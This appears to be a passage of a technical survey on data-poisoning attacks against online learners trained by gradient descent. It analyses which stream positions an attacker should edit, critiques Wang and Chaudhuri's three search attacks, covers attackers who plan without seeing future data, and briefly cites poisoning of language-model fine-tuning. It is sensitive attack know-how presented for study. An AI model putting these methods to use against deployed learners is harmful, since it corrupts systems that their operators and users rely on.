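For steps of the form $\eta_t=c/t$, a single number settles the matter. The product of the later shrinkage factors is roughly $(i/T)^{ac}$, because the sum of $1/s$ from $i$ to $T$ is roughly $\log(T/i)$. The position weight is then

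$$p_i \approx \frac{c}{T^{ac}}\; i^{\,ac-1}$$

Early edits have more effect if $ac$ is below 1, which makes the exponent negative, and late edits have more effect if $ac$ is above 1. The table's fast schedule has $ac=0.25\times2=0.5$, so the approximation predicts that the first example weighs 20 times as much as the last. The exact ratio is 22.6, and the difference comes from the first few positions, where the approximation is least accurate.

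When $ac=1$, every position has the same weight, $c/T$. The update becomes $w_{t+1}=(1-\frac1t)w_t+\frac{1}{at}z_t$, which keeps a running average of the values $z_t/a$, the same minimiser a batch learner would find. The order of the examples therefore makes no difference, and an attacker gains nothing from knowing it.

The tie is close to what textbooks recommend. *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan, 2011) takes $1/(\lambda t)$ as the default step, where $\lambda$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, and notes that the standard analysis fails when the step is much smaller. *Adaptivity of averaged stochastic gradient descent to local strong convexity* (2013) reports that a step of $C/n$ at example $n$ is often advocated, with $C$ larger than the reciprocal of the curvature. This choice makes $ac$ greater than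 1, which favours late edits.

Wang and Chaudhuri's fast schedule uses $\eta_0=0.1$, which makes its steps a tenth of the default for their regulariser, or $\eta_0=0.2$ on Spambase, which makes them a fifth. Such small steps can work because the learner starts from a classifier already trained on separate clean data and needs to move only a little. With the full $1/(\lambda t)$ step, the regulariser alone would bring $ac$ to 1, and any curvature from the data would push it higher. The start of the stream is therefore vulnerable under fast decay because of the small constant as well as the $1/t$ shape. A learner with the same shape and steps ten times as large should be more sensitive to edits at the end.

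### Why the regulariser is not the whole explanation

Setting $a=\lambda=0.4$ in the same calculation shows that the regulariser could not produce these position effects by itself.

| Schedule | $a=0.4$, regulariser only | $a=2$, regulariser and data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | last weighs 2.2 times the first | last weighs 55 times the first |
| Slow decay | first weighs 4.4 times the last | last weighs 103 times the first |
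| Fast decay | first weighs 228 times the last | first weighs 23 times the last |

When the learning rate decays slowly and the regulariser acts alone, an edit's weight falls until about position 156 and then rises slightly, but the start remains the best place. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks edited the end of the stream, so the curvature of the data has to be part of the explanation.

Under slow decay, the first and last examples have equal weight when $a$ is about 0.8. An attacker with 40 adjacent edits should compare whole blocks instead, and the last 40 positions outweigh the first 40 once $a$ exceeds about 0.54. Only a few early examples have large weights, so a larger budget favors edits near the end.

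The size of $a$ for a logistic learner depends partly on the curvature that the data contribute. An example $x$ adds at most $\|x\|^2/4$ to the curvature in its own direction, and less when the model is confident. At a margin of 3, the slope term is 0.045 instead of 0.25, so a confident model forgets more slowly. With 50 features between −1 and 1, the data could contribute as much as 12.5, well above the 1.6 that $a=2$ requires. With the two features of Wang and Chaudhuri's synthetic task, $a$ can't exceed 0.9. Wang and Chaudhuri do not report the curvature of their data, so the value of 2 is only illustrative.

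Curvature also differs between directions, so the best position for an edit depends on what the attacker wants to change. Suppose a spam filter has one weight per word. The data change a weight only when its word appears, so if an edit changes the weight of a rare word that never occurs again, only the regulariser will undo the change. For that weight $a$ is 0.4, and under slow decay the attacker should edit early. A late edit is better for a common word, because later messages keep correcting its weight. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) derive a general version of this effect for gradient descent in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. In their approximation, an example loses more of its influence on the final model when more of the later examples have similar gradients.

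Research on language models has found the same limit in a formula based on the regulariser alone. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) write the final weights of a network as a weighted average of its updates, with coefficients $\eta_i\lambda\prod(1-\eta_s\lambda)$. Each coefficient is $\lambda$ times the position weight with $a=\lambda$. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) used such coefficients in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* to predict how well a model retains the data from each stage of training, but they had to add a factor that discounts the early stages.

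Wang and Chaudhuri found their attacks more effective under fast decay than under the other schedules, and conjectured that the models depend critically on a few initial examples. The linear learner supports this only when the curvature is low. If the attacker changes $z$ by one unit at each of the 40 positions with the highest weights, then at $a=0.4$ the final weight moves by 0.70 under fast decay, 0.31 under slow decay and 0.19 with constant steps. At $a=2$ it moves by 0.14, 0.17 and 0.17, so fast decay is no longer the most exposed schedule. The conjecture may still be right for their data, but the existence of a few influential positions isn't enough to establish it, because the other two schedules also have them, near the end of the stream.

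### When every model counts

Under the fully-online objective, an edit counts in every model from its own position onward, so the attacker adds up its surviving effect after each update:

$$q_i = \eta_i\sum_{m=i}^{T}\;\prod_{s=i+1}^{m}(1-a\eta_s)$$

For $m=i$ the product is empty and equals 1. With a constant step the sum has a closed form:

$$q_i = \frac{1-(1-a\eta)^{T-i+1}}{a}$$

The effect of an edit made long before the end of the stream has time to fade almost completely, so the edit contributes close to $1/a$ in total, whatever its exact position. Only an edit near the end contributes much less, because the stream stops before its effect has faded. The next table gives the summed weights for the same learner, again with $a=2$.

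| Schedule | Example 1 | Example 200 | Example 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.005 |
| Slow decay | 1.81 | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| Fast decay | 10.8 | 0.21 | 0.0006 |

With constant steps, the weight loses only 12% over the first half of the stream, reaches half its initial value around position 334, and then drops quickly. The attacker therefore has little reason to prefer one position over another in the first half, but good reason to avoid the last few dozen. Under the semi-online objective, by contrast, those last positions are the best.

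Decaying steps tilt the balance further toward the start. For steps of $c/t$ the summed weight is approximately

$$q_i \approx c\,\frac{(T/i)^{1-ac}-1}{1-ac}$$

which falls with $i$ whether $ac$ is above or below 1. At $ac=1$ the expression becomes $c\log(T/i)$. Late edits therefore lose under this objective even with the larger textbook steps.

These sums assume that the attacker's gain is proportional to how far the weight moves, which is less reasonable here than for a single final model. An attacker who wants misclassifications needs the learner's weight to cross zero, and pushing it twice as far past zero produces no more of them. Making every edit at the start could push the weight far past zero for a while and then let it recover. The attacker may do better by saving some edits for later, even though each of those counts for less in the table.

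### Beyond the linear learner

In a model with many weights, the same formula holds as an approximation. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, estimate how the final model would change if the learner had skipped example $i$. For a learner that takes one example at a time, with $g_i$ as the gradient on that example, their estimate is

$$\eta_i\,(I-\eta_T H_T)(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{i+1}H_{i+1})\,g_i$$

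Here $H_s$, the Hessian of the loss at step $s$, replaces $a$. The estimate was meant for finding and removing harmful examples, but an attacker can also use it to look for influential positions.

For losses whose curvature stays between two positive limits, Hara and colleagues also bound the error of the estimate, and the bound contains the scalar product from the position weight. The bound guarantees that the error fades as later updates accumulate. But it is always larger than the estimate's greatest possible length, so it does not guarantee that the estimate ranks the positions correctly.

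Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, avoid the approximation by bounding the gap between two runs that differ in one example. If no gradient is longer than $L$, the differing example widens the gap by at most $2\eta_iL$. What the later, identical updates can do to the gap depends on the loss:

- If the loss is strongly convex, as the regulariser makes it, each sufficiently small step shrinks the gap by at least a fixed proportion of the step size.
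- If the loss is merely convex, small steps can't widen the gap, but they need not shrink it.
- If the loss is not convex, as in most neural networks, an update can widen the gap.

Erasure of early edits is therefore a property of certain losses and not of gradient descent in general.

Even for logistic regression, the linear model doesn't capture how the strength of a push depends on the learner's weights at the time. The position weight gives only the share of the push that survives, which is why the gradients in the three-step example put the positions in the wrong order. The linear model also treats $a$ as fixed, but an attack that drives the learner to confident mistakes lowers the slope term. The learner then recovers more slowly than the linear formula predicts, so the formula may underestimate the effect of early edits.

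Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how accurate first-order estimates of this kind are. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, removed single examples from single updates and compared the true change in validation loss with the estimate. For the simpler of the two networks, the rank correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 0.21 at 0.001. The estimates were also better for examples close to the end of training, because errors had less time to accumulate. The networks used a more complicated optimiser than OGD, so the numbers don't carry over, but the pattern should, which means an attacker should be able to predict the effect of a late edit more reliably than that of an early one.

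In the linear model, the effects of several edits add up, provided the edits leave $a$ unchanged. In logistic regression they interact, because each edit changes the model used to compute later gradients. The interaction is small in the three-step example, where reversing the first two examples together lowers the final weight by 0.847, about 1% less than the sum of their separate effects. It can be much larger over hundreds of steps. Once a run of poisoned examples has reversed the model's predictions, another of the same kind agrees with the model and changes the weight only slightly, while each clean example now produces a large change in the opposite direction.

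As a result, the most effective training sequences can look odd. Lessard and colleagues describe their optimal ones as seemingly circuitous. So although the $K$ positions with the highest individual weights are a sensible place to start a search, they may not be the best $K$ to edit together.

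## Choosing which examples to edit

The only sure way to find the best $K$ positions is to try every possible set, which is impractical for more than a few edits. Suppose the attacker could train the learner on an altered stream of 400 examples and score the result in one microsecond, which is optimistic for examples with 50 features. Trying every set of five positions would take about 23 hours, every set of ten about 800,000 years, and every set of 40 about $6\times10^{41}$ years.

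Wang and Chaudhuri therefore proposed three searches that examine only a small part of the possibilities. All three take the original stream, the edit budget $K$, a step size for gradient ascent and an iteration limit as inputs. They use the gradients from the backward pass and return each example to the feasible set after every move. The ascent step starts at $\sqrt d/100$, or about 0.07 for $d = 50$ features, and halves after 60 iterations.

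### Incremental: follow the largest gradient

The Incremental attack is a greedy search, which means that it always makes the move that looks best at the moment:

1. Run the learner through the stream and compute the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to every example.
2. Find the example whose gradient is longest.
3. Move that example one step along its gradient.
4. Repeat until $K$ different examples have changed or the search stops making progress.

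Each move needs a new forward and backward pass, so making 100 moves on each of 40 examples takes 4,000 passes. Wang and Chaudhuri say this attack takes a lot of computation and warn that it can get stuck in local optima, as greedy attacks on batch learners do.

The search can get stuck in another way if the attacker in the three-step example has two edits instead of one. The search moves the first example to −1, where its gradient is 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the second example and 0.07 for the third. Moving the first example further would help the attacker, but it is already at the edge of the feasible set. The published pseudocode therefore keeps selecting it without moving it until the iteration limit, and the second edit goes unused. A working version has to skip examples that can no longer move.

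Another drawback is that the search ends once $K$ different examples have changed, so the last of them may have moved by only one small step.

### Interval: find the best block

In the Interval attack, the attacker edits $K$ consecutive examples. The attacker tries every possible starting point, optimizing the $K$ examples together by gradient ascent, and keeps the block that gives the best objective. A stream of 400 examples has only 361 blocks of 40.

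Each pass now moves 40 examples, but the attacker has to repeat the whole ascent for every block. Trying all 361 blocks at 100 passes each takes 36,100 passes, nine times as many as the Incremental attack under the same assumption. Wang and Chaudhuri nevertheless describe Interval as the faster of the two. Their pseudocode can reduce the number of passes by trying only starting points on a regular grid. With every tenth starting point, the attack takes 3,600 passes.

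The grid can miss the end of the stream because the printed loop stops before the last possible starting point. Its starting points run from 0 in steps of ten, so the last block it tries covers examples 350 to 389 and leaves out the final ten. With a constant step size, edits to those final examples help a semi-online attacker most. In the linear model with $a=2$, a block that ends ten examples early has about 10% less effect on the final weight.

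The attack's main weakness is that it uses its whole budget on one block of the stream. This suits the fully-online objective badly, because the block does the most harm to the models that come just after it.

### Teach-and-Reinforce: an opening block, then regular reminders

Wang and Chaudhuri designed the third search for the fully-online objective. The attacker spends a share $\alpha$ of the budget on the first $\alpha K$ examples, to teach the learner a bad model, and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining stream to stop clean examples from undoing the lesson. After the opening block, the attacker edits every $s$-th example, where

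$$s = \left\lceil \frac{T-\alpha K}{(1-\alpha)K} \right\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For $T=400$, $K=40$ and $\alpha=0.25$, the opening block takes 10 edits. That leaves 390 examples and 30 edits, so $s=390/30=13$. Counting from 0, the attacker edits examples 0 to 9 and then examples 10, 23, 36 and so on up to 387.

Once the positions are fixed, the attacker runs the same gradient ascent as in the Interval attack. Wang and Chaudhuri tried $\alpha$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and kept the best. Each value took 100 passes, so the four took 400, a tenth as many as the Incremental attack.

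Rounding up can leave edits unused. With $K=160$ and $\alpha=0$, the formula gives $400/160=2.5$, which rounds up to 3. The attacker then edits every third example, which uses only 134 edits in a stream of 400 and leaves 26 unused.

A more serious limit is that no value of $\alpha$ puts all the edits in a block at the end of the stream. The search comes closest at $\alpha=0$, which places a tenth of the edits in the last tenth of the stream. In the linear model with constant steps and $a=2$, a block of 40 edits at the end moves the final weight about 3.5 times as far as 40 evenly spaced edits.

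### The 2018 experiment

Wang and Chaudhuri tested the three searches on four two-class problems:

- a synthetic mixture of two-dimensional Gaussian clusters
- handwritten 1s against 7s, from the MNIST collection
- sandals against boots, from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing
- spam against legitimate mail, from Spambase

Wang and Chaudhuri reduced both sets of images to 50 features by random projection. Each stream held 400 examples, and the attacker had a separate validation set of 200. The learner started from a logistic regression classifier already trained on another 400 clean examples, so the attacker had to damage a working model rather than keep an untrained one from learning. They ran every attack under both objectives and all three step-size schedules, averaged the test accuracy over eight runs, and plotted it against the share of modified examples.

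They compared the searches with two simpler attacks. The Offline attacker ignores the order of the data. It generates $K$ poisoned points with Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's 2012 method for support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin) and puts them at random positions. The Label Flip attacker reverses the labels of the first $K$, last $K$ or a random $K$ examples, and the curves show whichever did the most damage.

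### Where the edits went

The table summarises where the first two searches put most of their edits, and which $\alpha$ most often worked best in the third.

| Objective | Schedule | Incremental | Interval | Teach-and-Reinforce, best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-online | Constant | End | End | 0 |
| Semi-online | Slow decay | End | End | 0 |
| Semi-online | Fast decay | Start | Start | 0.75 |
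| Fully-online | Constant | Start (Gaussian, Spambase); spread out (both image tasks) | Start | 0.75 (Gaussian, Spambase); 0.25 (both image tasks) |
| Fully-online | Slow decay | Start (Gaussian, Spambase); spread out (both image tasks) | Start | 0.75 (Gaussian, Spambase); 0 (both image tasks) |
| Fully-online | Fast decay | Start | Start | 0.75 |

The semi-online rows agree with the linear model at moderate curvature. The Gaussian task is the hardest test of that agreement, because its $a$ can't exceed 0.9 and low curvature can make the start the better place to edit under slow decay. But Wang and Chaudhuri's position counts for Interval on this task come from attacks with 160 edits. For blocks that long, the end is the better place in the linear model once $a$ passes about 0.46, which takes only 0.06 from the data on top of the regulariser's 0.4.

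Some entries in the last column reflect the limits of the search. In the semi-online rows, the search could not choose a block at the end, so an $\alpha$ of 0 doesn't mean that even spacing is a good attack on the final model. The largest $\alpha$ Wang and Chaudhuri tried was 0.75, so where that value appears, a larger opening block might have done better.

The linear model fits the results less well under the fully-online objective. It favours early edits under every step-size schedule, and the Interval attack chose the start of the stream each time. With constant steps, an edit at the start has only a slight advantage over one later in the first half of the stream, so the spread-out edits on the image tasks are not very surprising. The results under slow decay are harder to explain, because the summed weight of an edit falls by more than 70% between the first example and the middle of the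 stream, yet the best Teach-and-Reinforce attack on the image tasks had no opening block of edits.

A plausible reason is that extra early edits add few mistakes once the learner gets most examples wrong. The linear model leaves out this effect. But it is not clear why the same thing didn't happen on Spambase, and Wang and Chaudhuri do not discuss the difference.

### Which attack did the most damage

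Incremental and Interval were the most effective attacks overall under the semi-online objective, and Teach-and-Reinforce was the most effective under the fully-online one. The best of the three also beat the Offline and Label Flip attacks.

Wang and Chaudhuri take the result against the Offline attacker as evidence that knowing the order of the data makes an attacker stronger. But the Offline attacker both places its points at random and builds them with a method for a different kind of learner, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Interval and Teach-and-Reinforce use the same ascent routine and differ only in the positions they try. When the target is the final model and the step size is constant or decays slowly, Interval edits a block at the end of the stream, while Teach-and-Reinforce spaces its edits evenly. Interval performs better overall on this objective, which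 is stronger evidence that position matters.

The exception was the two-dimensional Gaussian task, where the gradient-based attacks were not highly effective. The small number of features may be part of the reason. With every feature between −1 and 1, an example with two features has a length of at most 1.4, while one with 50 features can reach 7.1. Longer examples move the model more, so each edit can do less harm when there are only two features. Clean examples are also shorter in that case, so this can't be the full explanation.

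All three searches did more damage under fast decay than under the other schedules. The step sizes for the handwritten digits may explain this. Over the first 40 examples, the steps add up to 1.07 under fast decay and 1.13 under slow decay, so an attacker who edits those examples can push any one weight about equally far under either schedule. Over the next 360 examples, which are clean, the steps add up to 0.57 under fast decay and 2.73 under slow decay, so the slow-decay learner has far more opportunity to recover. With constant steps, the learner also recovers from early edits, and 40 edits anywhere in the stream can move a weight by at most 0.2.

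Wang and Chaudhuri used only one starting step size per schedule and dataset. The fast-decay learners they tested were easier to attack, but this may not hold for every schedule of the form $1/t$.

Wang and Chaudhuri also found the semi-online objective easier to attack than the fully-online one, as expected, since the semi-online attacker has to spoil only one model.

### How far the results reach

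The learners in the experiment were linear, the streams were short, and the budgets were large for an attack on a public service. When Wang and Chaudhuri counted the positions that the Interval attack edited, they used 40 edits on the image tasks, 80 on Spambase and 160 on the Gaussian data, which are poisoning rates of 10%, 20% and 40%.

The attacker was also clairvoyant. It needs this foresight to choose what to put in an example, because that requires gradients that run through all the later data, but to choose a block at the end it often needs to know only the schedule and when the stream will stop. The position results may therefore apply better than the attacks themselves to an attacker that can't see future data.

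Heuristic searches give only a lower bound on the possible damage. In Wang and Chaudhuri's study, Incremental could edit any positions, including those that Teach-and-Reinforce uses, yet it did worse on the fully-online objective, so it must have missed better attacks. Wang and Chaudhuri attribute this to local optima.

### Earlier attacks on stream learners

The work closest to theirs was *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams* (Burkard and Lagesse, 2017). It considers an attacker who wants a support vector machine trained on a stream to end up misclassifying one input chosen in advance. Such an attack can succeed without changing overall accuracy much, so an operator who watches only accuracy may miss it. Burkard and Lagesse examined how the attack affects the usual performance measures and proposed a new measure for detecting an attack in progress.

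Lin and Chan (2014), in *Causative attack to Incremental Support Vector Machine*, attacked a support vector machine that updates as new data comes in, although Wang and Chaudhuri later described poisoning in data streams as unexamined. Wang and Chaudhuri's contribution was to search for where to place the edits, and to cover broader aims than a single misclassified input.

### Better ways to choose a set

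Most later progress on choosing a set of examples comes from batch learning, where statisticians ask which $k$ examples would change a fitted model most if removed. Batch methods don't transfer directly to a stream. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the standard influence score gives identical examples the same value wherever they occur in training. The batch results are still useful because they show how greedy selection fails even when order doesn't matter.

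The crudest approach is to score every example once and take the top $k$. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that this can fail even in linear regression. One cause is that similar examples hide one another's influence. Suppose the data contain $c$ identical copies of an example with leverage $h$, a measure of how strongly an example pulls the fitted line toward itself. Removing all the copies has

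$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. For three copies with $h=0.3$ the factor is 21, so a group can matter enormously although each member looks unimportant. Effects can also cancel, so that removing two influential examples changes less than removing one of them.

Hu and colleagues found that rescoring the remaining examples after each choice partly solves the problem. The Incremental attack already does this, since it recomputes every gradient after every move. Both scoring once and rescoring remain in use. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) describes a one-shot attack that deletes or duplicates the observations with the largest gradients, and another that re-estimates the gradients after each change.

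Rescoring can't undo an early choice, however. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give a five-point example in which the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three. A greedy search picks that point first, so it can never reach the best set. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) contains a similar case with inserted points. The greedy attacker inserts 12, the best single choice, and then 10, but the best pair is 37 and 38.

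For one type of batch regression, Konrad and Kuschnig can find the best set exactly. When the model has a single slope to estimate, removing a set $S$ changes that slope by a ratio:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i}{\sum_{i\notin S} c_i}$$

Here $w_i$ combines the example's feature with its prediction error, and $c_i$ is the square of the feature. The algorithm starts with a guess $\rho$ for the best ratio, gives each example the score $w_i+\rho c_i$, and selects the $k$ examples with the highest scores. The ratio for that set becomes the new guess, and this repeats until the set stops changing. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the final set is optimal, and each round takes time proportional to the number of examples. The method relies on a ratio formula for the final model, and OGD with the logistic loss has no such formula.

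For gradient descent on data in a fixed order, Sosnin and colleagues use a search that can reverse the attacker's earlier choices. To speed up their exact solver, they start from the best label-flipping attack found so far, swap a few of the flipped examples for clean ones, retrain the model and keep any improvement. If no swap helps, they try larger ones. Once the search has covered every set within the budget, the best attack found is provably optimal, but covering every set is practical only up to about four flips. For larger budgets, the swaps still found strong attacks quickly. This method is the closest successor to the 2018 searches, and an attacker could apply the same swaps to the output of any of them. No published work appears to have tried this on Wang and Chaudhuri's streams.

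In much of the other theory since 2018, the attacker can't choose which positions to poison. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), each example in the stream is poisoned with a fixed probability, and the attacker controls only the content of the poisoned examples. The experiment on infrequent attacks in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* picks 10 of 100 datasets at random to poison. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) studies how to choose $k$ items from a stream as they arrive, but for evasion attacks on trained models. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded most when poisoned examples were spread evenly through fine-tuning.

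The attacker can also be limited by time instead of by the number of edits. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) measures how long before training an attack began and how much time passed between its first and last poisoned example. The second measure can differ greatly between attacks with the same edit budget. With 40 edits in a stream of 400, the Interval attack spans 39 steps from first edit to last, while Teach-and-Reinforce with $\alpha=0.25$ spans 387. An attacker with only brief access to the stream could carry out the Interval attack but not Teach-and-Reinforce.

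## Attackers who cannot see the rest of the stream

Wang and Chaudhuri search for edits by running the learner through the whole stream, scoring the result, and going back to improve the edits. On a live stream, the attacker has to pass each example to the learner, edited or not, before the next one arrives, and cannot change it later. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a problem in control theory, the study of how to steer a system that is also subject to disturbances. In their simplest test, attackers that could not see future examples came within 1% of one that could. Those attackers could edit every example, with a penalty for doing so, but researchers know much less about attackers with a fixed number of edits.

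### The control formulation

Let $z_t$ be the clean example that arrives at step $t$, and $u_t$ the example that the attacker passes on. If $u_t=z_t$, the attacker has left it alone. The formulation has four parts:

- The state is the pair $(w_t, z_t)$, the current model and the example that has just arrived.
- The action is the choice of $u_t$.
- The learner updates on $u_t$, which gives $w_{t+1}$. The next clean example is an independent draw from a distribution $P$ that never changes and that the attacker doesn't know.
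- The attacker pays a running cost at every step:

$$g_t = \beta\,R(w_t) + E(u_t,z_t)$$

As in Mei and Zhu's batch attack, $R$ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, and $E$ penalizes the edit. Here the penalty grows with the distance between $u_t$ and $z_t$. The constant $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

The attacker wants to minimise the expected value of

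$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t g_t$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, a cost 100 steps away counts for 37% of the same cost today. The discount also has a practical reading, as a 1% chance at each step that the stream will end. Since every model on the way enters the sum, this is a discounted form of the fully-online objective.

A policy is a rule that gives an edit for every state. It needs no record of earlier examples, because they affect the future only through the current model. Earlier examples still help the attacker estimate $P$.

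The formulation penalizes the size of each edit but does not limit how many examples the attacker may edit. In the experiments, $E$ is the squared distance between the clean and edited features, so moving one example by 10 adds a penalty of 100, while moving 100 examples by 0.1 each adds only 1 in total. The attacker therefore has good reason to make many slight edits, whereas an attacker limited to a fixed number of edits would make a few large ones.

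### Planning and learned policies

An attacker who knew $P$ could in principle compute the optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues propose two ways to approximate it from the examples seen so far. The first is planning with repeated re-optimisation, which engineers call model predictive control and use widely in the car, aerospace and petrochemical industries. At each step the attacker does the following:

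1. Draw an imaginary future of $h$ examples from those already seen.
2. Find the $h$ edits that would minimise the discounted cost over that future, using a general-purpose solver and the learner's update rule.
3. Apply only the first of these edits.
4. Wait for the next real example, and plan again.

The attacker leaves most of each plan unused, but never has to follow a forecast that has turned out wrong. In practice, one simulated future was enough, without averaging over many.

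Planning is slow because it solves an optimisation problem for every example. The alternative is to train a policy in advance with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method. DDPG trains two neural networks. The actor takes the state and outputs an edit. The critic estimates the discounted cost that will follow from making a given edit in a given state. Training adjusts the critic until its estimate for one step matches the observed cost of that step plus its discounted estimate for the next, and adjusts the actor to lower the critic's estimate.

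Zhang and colleagues trained the policy once, on examples collected before the attack, and then left it fixed, so choosing an edit takes almost no time. DDPG also doesn't need a formula for the learner's update, so it suits an attacker who can observe how the learner responds but doesn't know how the learner works.

### The price of not knowing the distribution

Both methods replace $P$ with an estimate $\hat P$, and an optimal policy for $\hat P$ may be a poor one for $P$. Suppose the running cost always lies between 0 and $C$, and the probabilities under $\hat P$ and $P$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy computed from $\hat P$ costs at most

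$$\frac{\gamma\, C\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

more than the best policy for $P$. The square in the denominator has a simple origin. At each step the attacker slightly misjudges what will come next, and a misjudgement can affect all the costs that follow, which add up to at most $C/(1-\gamma)$. The attacker repeats the error for an effective $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which supplies the second factor.

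If $P$ has only $N$ possible examples and the attacker has seen $n$ independent draws, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the extra cost is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2^{N+1}}{\delta}}$$

The bound shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so the attacker needs four times as many examples to halve it.

The theorem's rate is informative, but its numerical bound is too loose to be useful unless the number of draws is very large. With $\gamma=0.99$, a dataset of 1,000 distinct examples, 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, the bound on the extra cost is about $11{,}700\,C$, although no policy's total cost can exceed $100\,C$. The bound falls below $100\,C$ only after about 14 million draws. The theorem therefore can't explain why the attacks did well with 1,000 examples.

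The bound also covers less than the 2020 version suggests. That version presents it as how much an attacker loses by not knowing the true data sequence, but the attacker in the comparison knows only $P$, not the particular examples that $P$ will produce. Only experiments compare the attacks with a clairvoyant one.

### How close the attacks came to a clairvoyant one

The simplest experiment attacks a clustering algorithm called online soft k-means. The learner keeps two centres on a line and moves both slightly toward each new point, the nearer one by more. Clean points come from two clusters around −1 and +1. The centres start at −2 and +2 and would drift inward on clean data, but the attacker wants them at −3 and +3. With a step size of 0.01, $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, Zhang and colleagues recorded these costs over 500 steps:

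| Attacker | Discounted cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3643 |
| Greedy | 3372 |
| Planning, 100 steps ahead | 1265 |
| Learned policy (DDPG) | 1267 |
| Clairvoyant | 1256 |

The greedy attacker picks the edit with the lowest running cost at the current step. It achieved only 11% of the clairvoyant attacker's cost reduction relative to no attack, while planning and the learned policy achieved more than 99%.

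Ten tasks on real data gave similar results. Five used online logistic regression, on data such as banknotes, tumours and handwritten digits, and five used soft k-means. Zhang and colleagues drew each stream of 300 examples at random from a fixed dataset, and picked the learner's starting model and the attacker's target at random. The clairvoyant attacker had the lowest cost on all ten tasks. Planning matched it on the seven where the attacker could look 80 steps ahead, and the learned policy came close on most of them. On every task, the greedy attacker did only slightly better than no attack.

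On the other three tasks, all logistic regression with 25 or more features, the planner planned only 20 steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues had set the horizon so that planning took no longer than the 24 hours needed to train the DDPG policy, and larger problems take longer to solve. With the short horizon, planning behaved like a mixture of greedy and optimal attacks, and the learned policy beat it. Even so, 24 hours for 300 examples is almost five minutes per edit, which would be too slow for most live streams.

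These results weaken one objection to Wang and Chaudhuri's clairvoyant attacker, that nobody can know future emails. When examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, an attacker with a good sample of past data seems to lose little by not knowing future examples. None of these experiments tested drifting data, which would be harder to attack because the attacker's sample would go out of date.

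### Why good attacks pay early

Planning and the learned policy both made large edits at first, then smaller ones that kept the model near its target. On several of the logistic regression tasks, their cumulative cost rose above the cost of no attack during the first 50 steps and fell below it only later.

A learner with one weight shows why. Let each clean example be the number 0, and let the learner move 1% of the way toward whatever it receives:

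$$w_{t+1} = 0.99\,w_t + 0.01\,u_t$$

In this example, the learner runs online gradient descent with the squared loss and a step size of 0.01. The weight starts at 0, and the attacker wants to move it to 1. At each step, the attacker incurs a penalty of $u_t^2$ for sending $u_t$ instead of 0, plus $10(w_{t+1}-1)^2$ for the weight's distance from 1, with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$.

This problem has an exact solution. The optimal attacker first sends 2.48, which gives the attacker a loss of 15.7 on the first step, compared with 10 for doing nothing. Attacking gives a higher loss than not attacking for eleven steps. The edits then shrink toward 0.83, the weight settles at the same value, and the loss falls to about 1 per step. The early edits are worthwhile despite the high initial loss because they move every later model closer to the target, and because the weight is furthest from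 its target at the start.

Holding the model in place takes less editing than moving it, but the attacker can never stop entirely. If the attacker stops, clean data pulls the weight back by 1% per step, and only 37% of the displacement remains after 100 steps. Teach-and-Reinforce follows the same pattern, with an opening block of edits and then further edits at regular intervals, although Wang and Chaudhuri devised it as a rule of thumb.

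The one-weight learner also explains the effect of a short planning horizon. An edit's influence fades by 1% per step and the attacker discounts each step by another 1%, so the edit's benefit is spread over many steps. A 20-step plan includes only a third of that benefit, while an 80-step plan includes four fifths. A short plan therefore includes nearly all of the penalty for a large early edit but little of the benefit.

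### Greedy attacks that nearly match a clairvoyant one

In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti found that a greedy attack could do almost as well as a clairvoyant one, which looks like the opposite conclusion.

The attacker changes only the labels, not the features. Each new label is a mixture of the true label and the one the target model would give, in proportions the attacker chooses. The learner has already converged on clean data when the attack begins. The cost again combines the size of the changes with the distance between the learner's predictions and the target's, and the comparison uses the average cost per step once the attack has reached a steady state.

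For linear regression and a one-layer nonlinear model, the greedy attack had the second-lowest cost, just above that of the clairvoyant attack. A constant attack, which always uses the same proportions, had the highest cost. A policy trained by reinforcement learning did worse than the greedy attack and needed far more data and computation. For a two-layer network, the clairvoyant problem was too hard to solve, and the reinforcement-learning attacker could observe only the last layer of weights.

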